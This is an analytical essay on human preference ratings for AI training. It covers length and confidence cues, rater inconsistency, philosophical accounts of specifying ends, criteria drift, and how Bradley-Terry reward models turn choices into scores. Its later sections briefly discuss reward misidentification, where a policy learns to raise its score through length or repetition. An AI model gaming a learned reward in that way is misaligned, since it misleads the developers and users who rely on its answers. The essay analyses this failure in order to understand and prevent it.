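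Expertise may not explain the difference from PRISM, whose participants were ordinary online workers, because length also influenced the lawyers and conference reviewers in earlier experiments, who were experts too. Hou and colleagues also analysed a second dataset, ResearchQA, in which 31 people with or studying for PhDs compared answers to scientific questions. In that dataset, an extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points.

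That figure comes from only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, and the analysis did not adjust for which model had written which answer. If one model tended to write answers that were both longer and better, a preference for its answers would look like a preference for length. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientific training makes people indifferent to length.

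The task may matter more. PRISM's answers were a few sentences long, and going from 40 words to 80 can add an explanation that the user needs. SciArena's answers were already long, so extra text was more likely to take up reading time without adding much. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that people might prefer longer answers only up to a point, but they assume in their analysis that each extra character has the same effect. If some voters wanted more text and others wanted less, their preferences could cancel out.

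"Length" also means different things in the two analyses because their statistical controls differ. Hou and colleagues held constant the number of citations and the share of content that appeared in only one of the two answers. If a scientist picked the longer answer because it discussed an experiment that the other omitted, the analysis would attribute that choice to the extra content rather than to length. Length in their analysis is therefore closer to wordiness, which makes it less surprising that scientists did not reward it. Chen and colleagues had no measure of unique content, so their weight on length includes some of the value of the extra content.

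Controls can't be the whole explanation, though. Hou and colleagues ran much the same analysis on four AI judges' choices between the same pairs, and three of the judges favoured the longer answer by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation, so the method can detect a preference for length. When the researchers told the AI judges not to let length influence them, at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same.

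These results are correlations, as Hou and colleagues stress, and a missing correlation should be interpreted as carefully as a positive one. If the longer answers in SciArena tended to have an unmeasured flaw, such as poor organisation, it could have masked a real preference for length. Together, the two analyses suggest that people's preference for length depends heavily on how long the answers already are and what the extra words add.

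### Rating the same thing twice

Researchers who look for features that predict ratings assume that people would give roughly the same ratings again. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by looking in PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. They found 683 such pairs. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they counted as inconsistent.

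The 20% is hard to interpret because many of the inconsistent pairs were not true repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65, and someone who scores different answers differently may still be consistent. In 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs for being inconsistent, so this count doesn't measure how often people repeat their scores when they see exactly the same thing.

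The paper also gives a much higher estimate in its appendix, which counts 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same threshold and classes 55% of them as inconsistent. This larger count may include pairs of different answers to the same prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so PRISM's opening turns alone could supply up to 48,000 such pairs. Scores for different answers should differ, so if these pairs are included, the 55% figure is weak evidence of whether people contradict themselves.

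The 44 identical cases are more informative. In one, a participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another person rated a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 and 15. A neutral reply to a user who asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by likely cause. They called 25 non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. The constructed preferences included the scores for the reply about Kanye West, which might come across as balanced or as evasive. In four cases the model had only repeated the prompt but still received a middling or high score, which suggested that the participant had not read the reply. The remaining case seemed to involve a real but unsettled opinion about whether an AI system should agree with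 a political statement.

| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Task error | Unsettled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual question | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matter of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Values or politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing or other task | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues used the content to assign their categories, so every inconsistent greeting became a non-attitude. This weakens their case that the neat division between the upper and lower rows reflects something real about people. The scores provide little independent support, because the average gaps were similar, at 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences.

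The factual questions show how much this judgement affects the results. A correct explanation of geocaching has a clear standard, so the participant who scored it 89 and 15 may have been careless once, misread the answer or learned something between the two ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they could not observe what people were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. With only 44 cases, a few changes would alter the percentages considerably. The greeting alone could account for three of the 44 cases, because three scores make three pairs.

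PRISM's design raises another doubt. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeated scores as coming from different occasions, but several examples read like exchanges from the middle of a conversation, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." At that stage, participants saw two answers from one model. If the two answers were identical, the participant would have scored the same text twice, side by side. The scores could then differ without any change of mind, because the participant assumed there must be a difference or moved one slider to get to the next screen. Even where the occasions were separate, the whole task took about 70 minutes on average, so the gaps were much shorter than the months between Converse's opinion surveys.

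Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with the wording and content of what people rate. A few careless participants are therefore unlikely to account for all of it. Usually careful people could still have lapses, though, and greetings are where one would expect them. The slider must also have added inconsistency. Participants never saw their scores, so to give the same mark twice they had to find the same spot by eye, and Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of scale adds noise.

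### Ratings of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a second test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. No one rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for requests that meant the same thing in different words and found three pairs. The same person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%.

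The three pairs differ in ways the overall figure doesn't show. Two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2, and few people rated them very differently. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the individual differences cancelled out. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording seems to have moved people's ratings in the same direction, which collecting more ratings would not correct.

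One participant rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0, which is difficult to defend. The difference in averages is easier to understand, because a layperson might reasonably find a request that mentions ignoring alarms more worrying than one that mentions maximising power output. One researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and raters may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the equivalence on technical subjects.

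Ghafouri and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from a different measure, which they calculated for each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings

People with below-average ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm ratings was −0.65. In a simulation with five-person panels, removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers infer that inconsistency biases ratings towards permissiveness rather than just adding noise.

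This conclusion goes further than the measure allows, because the ratio compares ratings of *different* requests on one theme. Someone who gives 30 to a request for a story in which children tease a cat and 90 to a request for graphic torture is rating sensibly, yet these ratings raise the ratio. Someone who gives 95 to both gets a lower ratio and a higher average. Part of the correlation may reflect how sharply people distinguish mild requests from severe ones rather than how stable their opinions are. If so, selecting the stricter half of the raters would probably change some verdicts. The result does show that choosing which raters to exclude as unreliable can change what a dataset counts as harmful.

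### Inconsistency and surface cues

None of this shows that people rely on surface cues. When someone scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, its length, wording and tone are the same each time, so they can't explain the different scores. Random inconsistency would only have made the link between length and higher scores in PRISM harder to detect.

The reactor requests are more relevant, because the average rating shifted when the wording changed. But the change was to the wording of a request, and participants were rating harm. The ratings therefore don't show whether a longer or more confident answer has a similar effect on people without firm opinions.

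The two problems would be connected if length mattered most to people whose ratings were least stable, or for the prompts on which ratings varied most. Chen and colleagues found that the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people. People may decide anew each time what matters, as Slovic's account of constructed preferences suggests, or they may simply want long answers to some questions and short ones to others. Checking would require many more true repeats than PRISM contains. With about six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues could barely estimate any individual's weight on length. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of 0.02.

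## Whether such ratings decide what counts as better

The PRISM participant who gave the same greeting three very different scores had probably not decided what makes a greeting good. Someone who asks for shorter answers in every conversation, and marks long ones down, has apparently decided that shorter is better. Other people may work out what "better" means while they rate. Their choices would then help set the standard, and it would be odd to call a preference for long answers a mistake. Philosophers have an account of how people make a vague aim definite, which helps distinguish these raters from those merely swayed by a surface cue.

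### Making a vague aim definite

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward" their ends, not about the ends themselves. On a simple reading, deliberation is a search for methods, as when a doctor takes health as the goal and works out how to produce it. Aurel Kolnai rejected this view in the title of an essay, "Deliberation Is of Ends", while Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle meant something broader than a search for methods.

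Wiggins distinguishes two ways in which something can be "toward" an end. Some things bring about a goal that is already settled, as a cloak keeps a cold person warm or a drug relieves pain. Other things are constituents of an end, because having them counts in itself as achieving all or part of it. Suppose someone wants an enjoyable holiday and decides on a week's walking in the mountains. For this person, the walking would be the enjoyable holiday rather than a cause of it. By choosing it, they settle what their wish for a holiday amounts to. This is *specification of an end*, which means making a vague aim definite enough to guide choice, in a way the person can accept on reflection.

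Wiggins treats specification as partly an intellectual problem, so people can get it wrong. On his reading of Aristotle, we want things because we think them good, rather than thinking them good merely because we want them. So if a rater decides on the spot that helpful answers are long ones, that doesn't make it true.

Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) develops a fuller theory of how reflection can specify a vague end more and more adequately. His earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that a specification must fit the person's other ends, so that people can't specify an end however they like. This requirement rules out some specifications, though it may not single one out. For example, a rater who decides that a helpful answer covers everything has to fit that with their wish not to waste people's time.

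Not everyone accepts that the norms of practical reasoning let people criticise their ends as well as choose means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry lists this question among the subject's large issues. Richardson also considers a more practical doubt, that people don't bother to deliberate as far as their ultimate ends. That doubt seems more serious for raters who are paid by the task and spend a few minutes on each comparison. But they only need to work out what would make an answer about coffee helpful, which is a much smaller job than forming a view of the good life.

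### Four tests for a choice

These philosophers were not writing about ratings, but their account suggests four tests of whether a choice between two answers has specified an end:

1. The rater can state the choice as a way of achieving the original aim. "A helpful answer lets people weigh the evidence themselves, and the longer one did" would pass. "It looked better" would not.
2. The standard guides the rater's later choices in similar cases.
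3. The rater still accepts it after reflection, including after learning what influenced the choice.
4. The rater would revise it if given a good reason.

A standard has to last if it is to guide later choices, but it can still be revised as long as the changes have reasons. For example, a rater who usually prefers detail but picks the short answer for someone with chest pains has refined the standard. If a rater prefers detail in the morning and brevity in the afternoon and can't say why, there was probably never a standard to revise.

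A sincere reason given at the moment of choice may not last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine looking for a marketing job and to rate features such as a private office or a long commute. The students then chose between two offers, one with better pay and more holiday and the other with a private office and a shorter commute. Right after they chose, their ratings of the features favoured the chosen job more strongly than before. A week later the ratings had returned to about where they started. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers.

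A student could honestly have said, at the time, that a private office mattered a lot. Similarly, a rater who explains a choice by saying that detail is essential may briefly believe it because of the choice. However, the jobs were imaginary, and the students' choices did match their initial preferences, which the shift only exaggerated. Simon and colleagues expect more lasting effects when people meet unfamiliar features, as first-time parents do when they buy a pushchair, and AI answers may be unfamiliar enough to many raters for this to apply.

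Someone whose scores are unstable may still have a standard. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University scored the same human-written research idea, mixed in with AI-generated ones, on two occasions a median of 23 days apart. The two scores for overall quality agreed only moderately, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the ten-point rating scale, one person's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that the change was more than noise. Yet the importance the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable.

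So the second test should apply to a person's priorities, not to single scores. Someone can have the same priorities in March and April but rate the same idea's originality differently. The evidence that priorities were stable is limited, though, because Zhang, Wang and Chen estimated one set of weights for the whole group. Individuals could have changed their priorities in opposite directions without affecting the result.

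### From surface cues to unsettled ends

It is tempting to argue from the evidence on length and confidence that raters had no standard in mind:

1. Raters reward surface cues, such as length and a confident tone.
2. People rely on surface cues when they answer an easier question in place of a hard one.
3. People answer an easier question when they have not settled what the hard one is asking.
4. So the raters had not settled what "better" means.

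The experiments support step 1 well enough for length and for judgements of accuracy, though the scientists on SciArena did not prefer longer answers. Step 2 describes only one of several reasons raters rely on cues. Under the lens model, a rater may use length as an imperfect but useful sign of quality. Some people also want longer answers.

The argument fails at step 3. The psychology students who ranked Tom W.'s likely fields of study knew what the researchers were asking, but still answered by resemblance. Hosking and colleagues' raters had a definite question to answer about factual errors, and reported fewer of them when the tone was assertive. In both cases the criterion was settled, but applying it took effort or knowledge. We should therefore expect raters to use cues when they know what they want but can't easily check it, as well as when they don't know what they want.

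A weaker version of the argument would say only that cue use makes an unsettled criterion more likely. How much more likely depends on a ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(picks longer answer | criterion unsettled) ÷ P(picks longer answer | criterion settled but hard to check)

Suppose that raters with an unsettled criterion pick the longer answer 65% of the time, and that raters who want accuracy but can't check it do so 60% of the time, a ratio of about 1.08. If a rater was equally likely to be of either kind, seeing them pick the longer answer once would raise the probability of an unsettled criterion from 50% to 52%. Many choices by one rater would provide more evidence, but only to someone who knew the two rates, and nobody has measured them. If the effort of checking makes raters rely on cues like length more than a vague criterion does, the ratio could even be below 1, and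 relying on those cues would be slight evidence against an unsettled criterion.

### Substitution without a target

The argument also has trouble with attribute substitution, which requires an original question to replace. Steps 2 and 3 together require a rater who replaced that question without ever having had it. If the rater had a definite question about which answer was better, the criterion was already settled, and if not, the rater constructed a preference from whatever was prominent.

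One reply is that a rater could hold accuracy as a fixed minimum while leaving everything else open. The rater may be undecided about how long an answer on coffee should be, but sure that a false claim about blood pressure rules an answer out. If a confident tone leads this rater to accept the false claim, tone has substituted for a criterion the rater already had. Many people plausibly treat accuracy this way, given how much importance the PRISM participants said they attached to factual answers.

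But the reply doesn't save the argument. It places the substitution in the part of the criterion that was already settled, so we can't learn anything about the open part from the mistake. Labelling instructions also rarely treat accuracy as a minimum requirement, and both OpenAI's and NVIDIA's let other qualities outweigh it in some cases. A rater who accepts a wrong date for the sake of a much fuller explanation may be doing what the developer wanted.

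Another reply is that the target is the standard the rater would reach on reflection, whether or not they have reached it yet. Suppose a rater picks the answer with headings, but after an hour's thought would have cared only about whether the advice was sound. On this view, the rater has made a mistake by a standard that is in some sense already theirs.

This is a good reason to call the rating mistaken, but a weaker reason to call it substitution. Substitution is supposed to describe a person's thinking, and a rater can't have started with a question about a standard they had never considered. The reply also assumes that reflection would lead a rater to a single standard. If they would come to value brevity after reading one set of answers and thoroughness after reading another, there is no single standard that their present choice could have failed to meet.

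### Three raters

The four tests separate cases that look alike in the data, such as a rater who consistently prefers detailed answers, one who mistakes confidence for truth, and one who scores at random.

| Test | Wants detail | Takes confidence for truth | Scores at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can state the choice as a way of achieving the aim | Yes: detail lets people decide for themselves | Only by saying that the answer was accurate, which may be false | No |
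| The standard guides later choices | Yes | Yes, but only because the same cue keeps working | No |
| Accepts it after reflection | Yes, if the extra words carry information | No, after learning that confident answers were often wrong | Has nothing to accept |
| Would revise it for a good reason | Yes, for a user in a hurry | Drops the cue and keeps the aim | Scores change without reasons |

The rater who wants detail has specified an end. In Wiggins's terms, detail is a constituent of helpfulness for this person. The PRISM participants whose ratings matched their written requests about length may be real examples. A good check would be to pad an answer. If the rater also prefers an answer made twice as long by repetition, the rater is responding to length and has misdescribed it as detail.

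The rater who trusts a confident tone wants true answers and treats confidence as a sign of truth, since nobody thinks sounding sure makes an answer true. This rater may be as consistent as the first and agree with other raters just as well, so consistency and agreement can't show that a person has decided what counts as better. The mistake of trusting tone becomes visible only when someone checks the facts and the rater sees the result.

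Someone who scores at random has not decided what counts as better, and their ratings hardly express a view on it. But as the Duke researchers show, a person's scores can look fairly erratic while their priorities stay the same, so a few inconsistent ratings are not enough to conclude that someone is scoring at random.

### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides the most persuasive evidence that people decide what they want from AI answers while judging them. The researchers watched nine people who build products with language models, including software engineers, machine-learning scientists and startup executives, use EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. In the standard task, a model had read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known people, companies or other entities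 from each, with a sentence about each entity. It was not supposed to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to mark outputs good or bad and settle on a set of checks while thinking aloud.

Five of the nine participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what their criteria are partly by grading.

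The rule about hashtags is an example. Some outputs dropped the # sign from "#Nike" and listed Nike as an entity. One participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted it as long as the sign was gone. A third, unsure what to do about such cases, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The written rule was consistent with both the first and second participants' readings.

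This looks much like what Wiggins and Richardson describe. People started with a vague aim, met a case it didn't settle, and made the aim more definite. They could state the result and wanted to apply it to outputs they hadn't read yet. Several were glad they could go back and change earlier grades. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this very useful.

Other changes are harder to interpret. Two participants began by marking an output as bad if any of its entities was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that one common noun does little harm. Or they may have lowered the standard to suit the system they were grading, which someone grading a better system would have had no reason to do. Either way, they could state the new rule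 and apply it consistently, so only the test of reflection could show which explanation is right, and the study didn't include one.

One participant twice marked an output as bad, without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A person's standard can therefore change without their grades showing it.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts, where judges reach the best decision they can and keep thinking as new cases come in. On the philosophical account, this is not a defect, because a specified end should stay open to revision. But ratings from the first and last hours of a labelling project may then follow different standards, even if every rater was conscientious.

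*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, also starts from the finding that people discover criteria by engaging with outputs. It adds that scoring requires combining these criteria into rules that account for every input, including the awkward ones. This is close to Richardson's requirement of fit. A rater who rewards detail in one answer and brevity in another has two attractive principles but no standard until they work out how to combine them.

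The EvalGen participants were probably more likely than ordinary raters to specify their criteria. They were experienced developers who had volunteered, and the tool prompted them to put criteria into words. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers has much less reason to notice what they are deciding. The study also did not measure whether length or confidence influenced the grades.

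### Reacting to what is on the screen

When people form criteria by reading outputs, the outputs may shape those criteria. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, examined this with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. For each of three requests, such as one for weight-loss advice, participants wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three AI-written answers and refined or added to their criteria.

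Experts wrote many of the later criteria in response to faults in the answers. One dietitian read an answer recommending diets they considered potentially harmful, and added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. But experts also began to ask for features that the answers happened to have. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting before they saw answers. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian wanted a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. Experts also began to ask for encouragement and a positive tone after reading answers that had them.

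Surface cues had become part of the experts' stated criteria. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is a real change in people's criteria and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. They compare such a reaction to *overfitting*, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

The study's design can't show whether participants were discovering what they cared about or copying what they saw. Everyone saw the same three answers to a request, so their criteria would have converged either way. The researchers had also asked participants to note what they liked and disliked in the answers, which invites comments on visible features. But a dietitian who reads a well-organised list may well realise that patients would find it easier to follow.

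A criterion can be sound even if an output prompted it. The warning about the paleo diet also began as a reaction to an output, and it rests on professional knowledge that the dietitian had all along. But the criterion should still seem right when the output is gone. To test this, researchers could show one group answers with bulleted lists and another group equally good answers in paragraphs, then have both judge a new set some weeks later. If each group preferred the format it had seen first, people would mostly be reacting to what they had been shown. If the groups agreed, they would more likely have discovered something they had wanted all along.

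### Discovered or made

Consumer researchers disagree about that last possibility. In 2008 Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, argued that psychologists had exaggerated how far people construct their preferences. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, summarises his argument that researchers had often chosen methods that made construction effects likely at the expense of realism, and that *inherent preferences*, which can lie dormant until something brings them out, are common and important. Simonson thought these preferences show most clearly when people experience a thing rather than just read a description of it.

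If Simonson is right, a rater can be wrong about what they themselves prefer. Someone may pick the long answer about coffee because it looks thorough, then find that they never read past the second paragraph. There was already a fact about what suited them, and they missed it by relying on length. The reply that appeals to a reflective standard would then be much stronger, because raters could discover such facts through reflection or experience.

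Another paper from the same exchange, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), replies that constructed preferences can be stable and that it is unclear what an inherent preference is. Someone who constructs the same preference from the same materials each time will look just like someone who had it all along. The paper recommends studying the conditions under which preferences become stable.

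This seems the more useful approach for ratings. We can't easily establish whether someone had a dormant liking for detail, but we can fairly easily find out whether they still like it next month, with different answers and after using some of them. Ordinary rating provides little of the experience that Simonson thought important. Raters usually judge advice on someone else's behalf and never act on it. Even the PRISM participants, who asked their own questions, scored each answer before they could try it.

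### Who is entitled to set the standard

Even if a rater's carefully considered definition of "better" passes all four tests, it doesn't follow that the developer should adopt it. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers use ratings in three different roles, usually without saying which.

Raters can have three roles, and their ratings decide what counts as better only in the third, *authority*. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the developer, so they should choose as the developer would, and the developer can freely overrule them. Under *evidence*, ratings are grounds for believing something about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, raters have some right to decide, and the developer has a reason to follow them because of who they are, even without believing that they are correct.

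Coyne doesn't discuss length or confidence, but the three roles imply different verdicts on a rater who relies on them.

| Role of the rating | Standard it should meet | When relying on a cue is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer's | When the developer would not reward the cue, however sincerely the rater likes it |
| Evidence about facts | The truth | When the cue leads the rater to a worse judgement than they could otherwise have made |
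| Evidence about a community's preferences | What its members want | When the choice misrepresents what they want; a real liking for length is no error |
| Authority | Any reasonable reading of the question | When the rater would disown the choice on reflection |

The rater who wants detail is therefore making an error if the developer wants short answers, but supplying good data if the developer wants to know what people like. The rater who is taken in by confidence goes wrong in most roles, though the same rating could be useful in a survey of which tone people enjoy. Random scores are useless as extension or evidence. Their status as an exercise of authority is less clear, since a panel might have every right to decide and still click at random. Coyne holds that authority depends on who the raters are and not on what they say, but also that their judgement must be a reasonable view of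 the question, which a random click hardly is.

Shared reliance on a cue is especially harmful when ratings are used as evidence about facts. Coyne notes that adding raters usually strengthens the evidence, by the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem. If 25 raters each have an independent 60% chance of picking the more accurate answer, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. But if all 25 simply pick the more confident answer, and that answer is the more accurate one in 60% of pairs, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. The other 24 raters then add no information, even though all 25 agree.

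Raters have authority only under demanding conditions, and Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has any. The raters would have to be a random or representative selection of the population, something like a small legislature, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by them. Few rating projects come close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened contractors partly by how well the contractors agreed with them. Coyne classes that as extension. He classes Anthropic's 2022 project, which left the meaning of "helpful" to its raters, as evidence. In neither case did a rater's choice, however carefully considered, settle what counts as better.

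Coyne recommends splitting the work by quality and giving each quality its own role. Style would mostly be a matter of extension, because the developer may decide the style of its own product. Judging whether a medication dose is correct calls for evidence, and deciding whether a system should take a stand on a political controversy calls for authority. For length, this would mean that the developer decides how long answers should be and raters no longer influence it by accident.

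Splitting the question would be an improvement if raters could judge the qualities separately, but the experiment with padded peer reviews suggests they may not be able to. The developer would also need to have decided what style it wants, and may not have done so for the coffee question.

Vague instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to apply. Coyne points out that when OpenAI told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a rater could not tell whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of those words or the community's. Raters will presumably resolve this differently. One might pick the long answer because they think the company wants it, another because they like long answers, and a third because it seems more likely to be true.

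## What a reward model can infer from these ratings

Raters who pick the long answer about coffee for different reasons produce identical training data. A reward model learns to score answers from those choices alone, although the raters' reasons bear on what the AI system should do next.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each choice as:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

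Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request. If the scores are equal, raters should pick each answer half the time. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual way of finding the scores in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For each rating, the current scores imply some probability that the actual winner would win. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the model confidently expected the other answer to win. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the penalty is smallest when the model also predicts p, which means:

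r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If A wins 75% of the time, the gap between the rewards for A and B is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap depends on how often raters prefer A, not how strongly. If nearly all raters slightly prefer A, the gap will be larger than if a bare majority prefers A because they think B is dangerous.

The choices also don't determine the overall level of the scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one request changes none of the predictions. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the trained system either, so this ambiguity is harmless.

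### A worked example

Suppose that every pair in a dataset sets an accurate short answer against an inaccurate long one. Raters pick the accurate answer 80% of the time when the criterion is settled and 20% of the time when it is not. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the criterion is unsettled for 60% of prompts, the accurate answer wins 44% of comparisons overall:

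(0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.44

A reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt learns a score gap of ln(0.44/0.56), or about −0.24, so it scores the inaccurate answer slightly higher.

The next stage of training turns it into a strong one. If training runs until it can improve no further, the policy's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

reference × exp(r / β)

where "reference" is the probability before this stage, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises change. Suppose that the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and that β is 0.1. The odds of the accurate answer become exp(−0.24/0.1), or about 0.09 to 1, so the policy gives it only about 8% of the time.

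With β at 1, the policy would have reproduced the raters' 44%. Setting β to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, which turns a small majority into a large one. The result is therefore very sensitive to the share of unsettled prompts. If that share were 40% instead of 60%, the accurate answer would win 56% of comparisons, and the policy would give it 92% of the time. Real training may stop early, so the 8% is the result of training to completion, not a forecast for any particular system.

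The size of the scores also affects the policy, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

A better reward model might infer from a prompt's wording whether raters had a settled criterion. It would then learn a separate gap for each kind of prompt.

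| Prompts | Accurate answer's share of raters' choices | Score gap | Accurate answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, if the model cannot tell them apart | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| Settled criterion | 80% | +1.39 | Over 99.9% |
| Unsettled criterion | 20% | −1.39 | About one in a million |

The policy now gives the accurate answer on about 40% of prompts instead of 8%, but it almost never does so on the unsettled prompts. The reward model has made no error there, because it is trained to predict raters' choices, and raters chose the long answer four times out of five. A developer could make the model extend the preference for accuracy from the settled prompts to the unsettled ones. That would assume that people want accuracy in both cases, which may well be right but does not follow from the ratings.

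In the example, the long answer is always the inaccurate one, so the reward model could learn to reward length, the headings that tend to come with length, or even inaccuracy itself. All three features predict the ratings equally well until the policy writes something new, such as a long, accurate answer. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the general form of this failure, in which a learned reward predicts held-out choices well but leads to bad behaviour once a system is trained to maximise it.

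### Three readings of the same choices

Suppose that longer answers win 60% of comparisons in a more varied dataset. Raters might value length in itself, use it as a stand-in for the accuracy they want, or correctly recognize that the longer answers are better. All three explanations imply the same 60% win rate and score gap of about 0.41.

How the policy should behave depends on why raters preferred the longer answers. If they value length, the policy should write more. If they use length as a stand-in for accuracy, it should get its facts right and ignore length. If the longer answers won because of what they contained, it should add useful material and stop when there is none left. The difference between these explanations may hardly show in the original answers, but it becomes large once the policy learns to raise its score by repeating itself.

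Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the 60% more precise but gives no reason to prefer one reading over another. Lamparth and colleagues note that no amount of preference data fully determines the reward, so a feature unrelated to quality can be indistinguishable from one that is related to it.

Ratings of different pairs help somewhat. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, padding raised scores, which is evidence against the third reading for those reviews. The result is consistent with the other two, because people who like length and people who take it as a sign of care could both prefer a padded review.

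Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a set of values and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of values, some planner would produce exactly those actions. For example, someone who wants long answers and chooses well behaves just like someone who wants short answers and always picks the wrong one.

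Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity, and some absurd explanations are simpler than any sensible one, such as that the person values nothing and just happens to act this way. This part of the argument is less rigorous, since complexity depends on the language used to describe the explanations. People do infer each other's wishes successfully, but on this account they do so because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula has one such built-in assumption, that raters choose according to what they value, with some random noise.

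### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what the formula produces when that assumption is false. It uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a passing lapse of judgement, or the criterion the rater was using. In the worked example, the hidden context is whether the criterion was settled.

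Their main theorem says that the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here amounts to an answer's average winning share against all the others. The argument goes as follows:

1. In any one context, the rater picks the answer that is worth more in that context. Over all contexts, A beats B in some share of comparisons.
2. At the best fit, the model's predicted wins for each answer, added up over all its rivals, must match the actual wins. If they didn't, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit.
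3. The higher an answer's score, the more wins the model predicts for it.
4. So ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by total wins, which is their Borda count.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. The researchers also add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking.

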